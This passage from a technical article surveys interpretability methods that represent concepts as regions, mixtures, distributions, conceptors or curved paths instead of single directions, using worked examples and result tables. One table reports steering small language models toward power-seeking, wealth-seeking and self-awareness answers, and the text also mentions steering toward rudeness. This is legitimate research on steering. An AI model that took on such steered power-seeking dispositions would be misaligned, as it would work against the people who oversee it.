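Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of bird, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. On held-out examples, the regions were substantially more accurate than the linear classifiers used to compute CAVs, especially in the later layers. They attribute the smaller gap in earlier layers to the higher number of dimensions there, which makes it easier to separate the examples with a flat surface.

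A kernel of this kind depends only on distances, so high dimension can also weaken it. Suppose activations vary in 4,096 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the centres of the tiger and lion clusters are 10 apart. Two tigers are then typically 90.5 apart, while a tiger and a lion are typically 91.1 apart. If the researcher first reduces the activations to ten axes that include the gap, these distances become 4.5 and 11.0, which a kernel can easily tell apart.

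### Overlap and sensitivity

A region has no single direction, so Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the TCAV score with a TCAR score. It is the share of a class's examples $X_k$ whose activations lie in the concept's region $H_C$:

$$\mathrm{TCAR}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : a(x) \in H_C\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

They then correlated both scores with the share of each class's examples that have the concept according to human annotations:

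| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates the quantity that the annotations record. TCAV measures whether a small step towards the concept would raise the output for the class. If a network recognised tigers by shape alone, the TCAR score for "striped" could still be 1, as long as the activations encoded stripes. In the earlier example where the output depended entirely on stripes, TCAR would correctly be 1 while TCAV was 0.52. TCAR can therefore detect a concept that TCAV misses, but it can't show that the concept affects the prediction. A fairer test of the curved boundary would compare TCAR with the share of examples on the concept's side of a linear boundary.

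Crabbé and van der Schaar also examined a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, trained on the records of 171,942 men. Their classifiers recovered the five grades doctors use with 90–100% accuracy, although the network was never given the grades as labels. However, they used a linear kernel here, so each "region" was one side of a flat surface. The two scores that determine the grade were also among the network's inputs. The result shows that the network preserved medically useful information, but it isn't evidence that representing the grades required a region.

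### Many centres fitted at once

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit thousands of centres without any concept labels. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, describes an activation in region $k$ as

$$a = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centroid, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions in which activations vary within the region, $z$ gives the position along those directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. They trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations per mixture.

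A familiar concept often covered several regions. One neighbourhood had separate regions for emotions such as happiness and surprise. In a sample of 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. The mixture does not show which regions make up "emotion", so a researcher still has to group them.

Shafran and colleagues steered the model by moving an activation part of the way towards a region's centroid, replacing $a$ with $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\mu_k$. In most settings this worked better than adding a difference of means, although prompting and a supervised method did better still. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results. They judged each centroid by a description of its own region, so they did not test whether several centroids together steer a broad concept better than one.

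Centroids alone are sometimes enough. In a test of whether replacing part of an activation changes the model's answer, they scored 86% in Gemma for an entity's continent, and adding the directions inside each region did not change the score. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, leaving out those directions reduced the score from 80% to 39%.

### A distribution over vectors

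A concept vector depends on the examples used to compute it. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, represent this variation with what they call a Gaussian concept subspace. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions that fit the concept and 5,000 that did not. They drew 1,000 of each, trained a linear classifier and recorded its direction $w_m$. After repeating this 1,000 times, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the directions:

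$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_w,\ \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_d^2)\big), \qquad \mu_w = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{m=1}^{1000} w_m.$$

The distribution has one centre, and its spread measures how much the direction changes from sample to sample. The spread does not represent clusters among the examples, because every random sample contains roughly the same mix of subgroups. If 80% of the striped animals in the pool are tigers, a sample of 1,000 will nearly always contain between 775 and 825 tigers. The distribution would be narrow, but a difference of means from any such sample would rank zebras below the plain animals.

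In the three models Zhao and colleagues tested, the directions for a concept had cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9 with one another. This suggests a single direction with some uncertainty, though a stable blend of several subgroups would give similar values. Training each classifier on one subgroup at a time could distinguish these cases. If the directions formed clusters, a single bell curve fitted to them would again be centred between them.

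The steering results give little reason to prefer the distribution. Zhao and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat towards more joyful film reviews. The best joyfulness score was 2.98 with vectors sampled within one standard deviation of the centre, 3.02 with a single classifier trained on all the data, and 1.80 with a difference of means. They averaged the sampled vectors before steering, which turned the distribution back into one vector. They also tried wider ranges, up to five standard deviations. All the ranges have the same centre, so their averages should be nearly identical, yet at one steering strength their scores ran from 1.68 to 2.98, which is too much noise for small differences between methods to mean much.

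### Conceptors

A conceptor is a filter that preserves the directions in which a set of activations varies most and shrinks the others. If $R$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the filter is

$$C = R(R + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how strongly the filter shrinks the activation. Along a main axis with variance $r$, the filter multiplies the activation by $r/(r+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, variances of 9, 1 and 0.1 give factors of 0.9, 0.5 and about 0.09.

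Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, study filters fitted to two opposite poles, such as positive and negative reviews. If the poles have shares $p$ and $q$ of the examples, covariances $R_+$ and $R_-$, and a difference of means $\delta$, the covariance of all the examples together is

$$R_{\text{pool}} = pR_+ + qR_- + pq\,\delta\delta^{\top}.$$

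They prove that the resulting filter is the sum of three parts:

$$C_{\text{pool}} = \bar{C} + D_\mu + J_R.$$

$\bar{C}$ is the weighted average of the filters fitted to each pole separately. $D_\mu$ comes from the separation between the poles' means and acts along a single direction, which is the difference of means corrected for the spread within the poles. $J_R$ comes from differences in how the two poles vary, and is zero if their covariances are equal.

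In one dimension, suppose the poles have variances of 9 and 1, equal shares, means 4 apart, and $\lambda = 1$. The separate filters are 0.9 and 0.5, so $\bar{C} = 0.7$. The average variance is 5, which gives a filter of 0.833, so $J_R = 0.133$. The distance between the means raises the variance to 9 and the filter to 0.9, so $D_\mu = 0.067$.

To see whether such filters generalise, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues left out one group of examples at a time. For depression, they wrote matched sentences about fourteen facets, including sleep, appetite, worthlessness and withdrawal. One sentence in each pair expressed a symptom, and the other described ordinary functioning or well-being. They took the 20 strongest directions from thirteen facets and measured their coverage of the fourteenth, which is the share of the squared length of its difference of means that these directions capture. They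 did the same for reviews from three websites and tweets on five political topics. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier that used only the direction from $D_\mu$ to recognise depression in the omitted facet. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Coverage, reviews | Coverage, politics | Coverage, depression | One-direction accuracy, depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 75.5 | 51.7 | 69.8 | 98.5 |
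| Gemma-2-9B | 74.3 | 48.5 | 73.0 | 99.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 96.0 | 74.0 | 92.2 | 94.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 57.7 | 81.6 | 97.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42.7 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 97.4 |

In OLMo, twenty directions covered only about 30% of the contrast for a new facet of depression, yet one direction classified nearly all the sentences correctly. Coverage can also be high for reasons that have little to do with the concept. In Qwen, directions fitted only to the depressed sentences covered 88.5% of the contrast, perhaps because a few directions dominate all of that model's activations.

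These results suggest that depression doesn't need several centres for detection, even though it looks like a heterogeneous category. In 25 of 30 comparisons across all three concepts, the single direction classified sentences better than the twenty did. However, the depressed sentences are also gloomier than their counterparts, so the direction may partly detect negative tone.

The full filter reconstructed the omitted contrasts better than versions without $D_\mu$, $J_R$ or both in all 270 comparisons. But adding either part makes the filter shrink activations less, and a filter that changed nothing would have no error. When the researchers scaled the filters to the same total strength, the full filter did better in 137 comparisons and worse in 133. When they kept only the 20 strongest directions of each filter, at equal strength, the full filter did better in 251 of 270.

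They also used the filters to steer the models' writing. A judge model preferred the steered text to the unsteered text, for expressing the intended pole, 47.1% of the time with the full filter, 50.1% with a filter limited to one direction, and 13.4% with an added difference of means. Filtering thus seems to have helped more than the extra directions did. (Simply prompting the model reached 74.4%.)

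A conceptor uses only covariance to describe shape, so it can't distinguish two clusters from one elongated cloud with the same covariance. It can still sometimes handle an either-or category. A conceptor fitted only to the striped animals keeps the diagonal from tigers to zebras and removes the one from lions to cows, but one fitted to all four animals shrinks both diagonals equally and doesn't separate striped from plain.

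### Steering along a curve

Curveball steering, the method Raval and colleagues propose, moves activations along curved paths. It uses the kernel $(a \cdot b + \gamma)^p$ with $p = 2$ or 3, which has the effect of adding products of coordinates as new coordinates. A function $\phi$ maps each activation to the main axes of this larger space. The researchers compute a difference of means there, scale it to length 1 to get $\hat{z}$, and replace $a$ with

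$$\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(a) + \alpha\hat{z}\big) + \big[a - \phi^{-1}(\phi(a))\big],$$

where $\phi^{-1}$ is an approximate inverse. The part in square brackets restores what the mapping loses.

The method still uses one difference of means, but in a space where that difference can capture more information. In the stripes example, the product of the two coordinates is +1 for striped animals and −1 for plain ones, so the means are no longer equal. Mapping the result back to the original space is harder. A lion is equally far from the tigers and the zebras, so an inverse that blends training examples could put it halfway between them.

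Raval and colleagues tested the method on two small models using multiple-choice questions about four behaviours. The table shows the largest increase in the probability of choosing the behaviour, in percentage points:

| Behaviour | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
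| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |

Curveball's advantage disappeared with open-ended answers. Across four traits and two models, linear steering did better in four cases, Curveball in three, and they tied in one. For rudeness in Llama, linear steering raised the judge's score by 85.7 points and Curveball raised it by 26.1.

Raval and colleagues offer evidence that different activations need different directions. They clustered Llama's activations for answers that did not show corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, and computed a separate steering vector for each cluster. These vectors were far from the overall vector and formed clusters of their own. But corrigibility in Llama is the only multiple-choice case where linear steering did better, so the clusters did not lead to better steering.

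The clustering could have produced some of the differences between these vectors. Suppose every pair of answers has the same true difference plus independent noise. Grouping the negative answers by their activations also groups them by their noise, so subtracting each group's centroid gives a different vector for each group. A stricter test would define the clusters on one set of activations, compute the vectors from another, and check whether the clusters just reflect the answer letters.

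### Several dimensions or a better starting point

Many concepts have more than two values. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compare ways of representing six such concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They draw points from each representation, mix them into a model's activations and have a judge model read the resulting text. The final score, from 0 to 2, combines whether the text mentions the concept, whether it follows the original instruction, how fluent it is and how varied the examples are.

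The one-dimensional method is an ordinary difference of means. The multidimensional version starts from the differences between the centroids of the concept's values, such as cat and sparrow, and finds the main directions among them. It then samples points

$$s = b + Lz, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $b$ is the concept's centroid and the columns of $L$ are those directions. In Gemma-3-1B, the one-dimensional method scored 1.04 and the multidimensional one 1.59.

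The methods differ in starting point as well as number of dimensions, because the one-dimensional method has no offset $b$. To separate these effects, Appapogu and colleagues sampled in all directions around the concept's centroid, without choosing any directions from the data. This scored 1.39, so the centroid alone accounted for more than half the gain. But in the other three models, sampling around the centroid did much worse, so the choice of directions also mattered there. Once a method had the right offset, going from 1 to 16 directions usually made little difference.

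The scores for variety show a similar pattern. The multidimensional method raised them only from 1.42 to 1.53, while it raised the score for mentioning the concept from 0.63 to 1.64, which accounts for most of the improvement.

A centroid can be a useful starting point for sampling even if it lies in an empty region. The average of the seven days of the week lies inside the ring they form and represents none of them, but sampling around it scored 1.81 in Gemma-3-1B, compared with 1.12 for the one-dimensional method. In Gemma-3-27B, a curve fitted through all seven days scored highest of the steering methods, at 1.93. In larger models, prompting usually matched or beat all the steering methods.

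### What extra centres cost

The methods have different assumptions and costs:

| Replacement | Assumption | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept activation region | Nearby activations have the same label | Tuning a kernel and comparing activations with stored examples | Irrelevant dimensions dominate the distances |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Activations form many clouds, each varying in a few directions | About 45,000 numbers per region in a 4,096-dimensional layer | The concept covers several regions that nobody has grouped |
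| Gaussian concept subspace | The concept has one uncertain direction | Training about 1,000 classifiers | Subgroups need different directions |
| Conceptor | The largest variation is worth keeping | Estimating a covariance matrix | Variation in topic or wording is larger |
| Curveball steering | A low-degree polynomial captures the curve | Thousands of examples, and extra computation for each token | The inverse is inaccurate or ambiguous |
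| Centroid plus several directions | The concept's values spread around one centre | Examples of many values | Points between the values have no clear meaning |

One objection to extra centres is that they fit noise. Suppose a category has two equally large subgroups whose true centres are $\Delta$ apart, and the researcher has $n$ examples that vary in $d$ dimensions with standard deviation $s$. As an estimate of either subgroup's centre, the pooled centroid has an average squared error of

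$$\frac{\Delta^2}{4} + \frac{s^2 d}{n}.$$

A separate centroid avoids the first term but uses only half the data, so its error is $2s^2 d/n$. Separate centroids are therefore more accurate only if

$$\Delta > 2s\sqrt{d/n}.$$

With 250 examples in 4,096 dimensions, separate centroids work better than a single one only if the subgroups are more than 8.1 standard deviations apart. If the activations vary in only 50 dimensions, 0.9 standard deviations is enough. A researcher who doesn't know $d$, the number of dimensions in which the activations vary, can compare separate centroids with a single one on held-out examples. A curved boundary needs the same test, along with a matched control like those used for nonlinear probes.

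Extra centres are also harder to name. Shafran and colleagues had a model read 25 texts from each region and describe what the texts had in common. The model and the human annotators rarely chose "no pattern". This may mean the regions are coherent, but readers can find a theme in almost any collection.

The number of centres is also partly the analyst's choice. In Gemma, larger mixtures had many more narrow regions, often built around one word, while most of Llama's regions remained broad even when there were 32,000 of them. So the same number of centres can divide two models differently, and neither division necessarily matches the distinctions people care about.

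### Redefining the concept

A researcher can also define several narrower concepts instead of giving one concept several centres. "Desperate" would become "desperate about money" and "desperate about illness", each with its own examples and counterexamples. The calculation is much the same as for two labelled centroids, but the claims are easier to test. For example, the researcher can check whether the vector for desperation about money works on new stories about money. The analyst still chooses how to divide the category, but the names make that choice visible, so readers can disagree with it.

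Splitting can go too far. Tigers photographed by day and by night could become separate concepts, as could tigers in grass and in snow. A reasonable rule is to stop when a separate vector no longer outperforms the pooled one on held-out members of the subgroup. By this rule, a depression detector probably doesn't need fourteen parts. Each facet in the conceptor study had only seven pairs of sentences, and a single direction already classified 95–99% of the sentences from held-out facets correctly, though steering might still need the split.

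The best way to divide a category may not match how its examples cluster. In the conversation about chakras, a probe came to classify the false answers as "factual". A separate centroid for each conversation would require new labelled examples every time the topic changed. It would be more useful to distinguish "true" from "what this character would sincerely claim", and to collect examples where the two disagree.

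Narrower concepts don't help when the members of a category share only a purpose. The category "things to save from a fire" could be split into pets, documents and heirlooms, each of which might have a good centroid. But none of those centroids would show why someone would save the dog before the passport. To explain that, the researcher would need a direction that represents the goal.

A set of narrow concepts can also leave gaps. If a company replaces "harmful request" with separate detectors for malware, poisons and harassment, it will know much better what each one detects, but a request for help with a new kind of fraud may set off none of them. The company could keep a pooled detector alongside the narrow ones and use the requests that only the pooled detector catches to decide which concept to define next.
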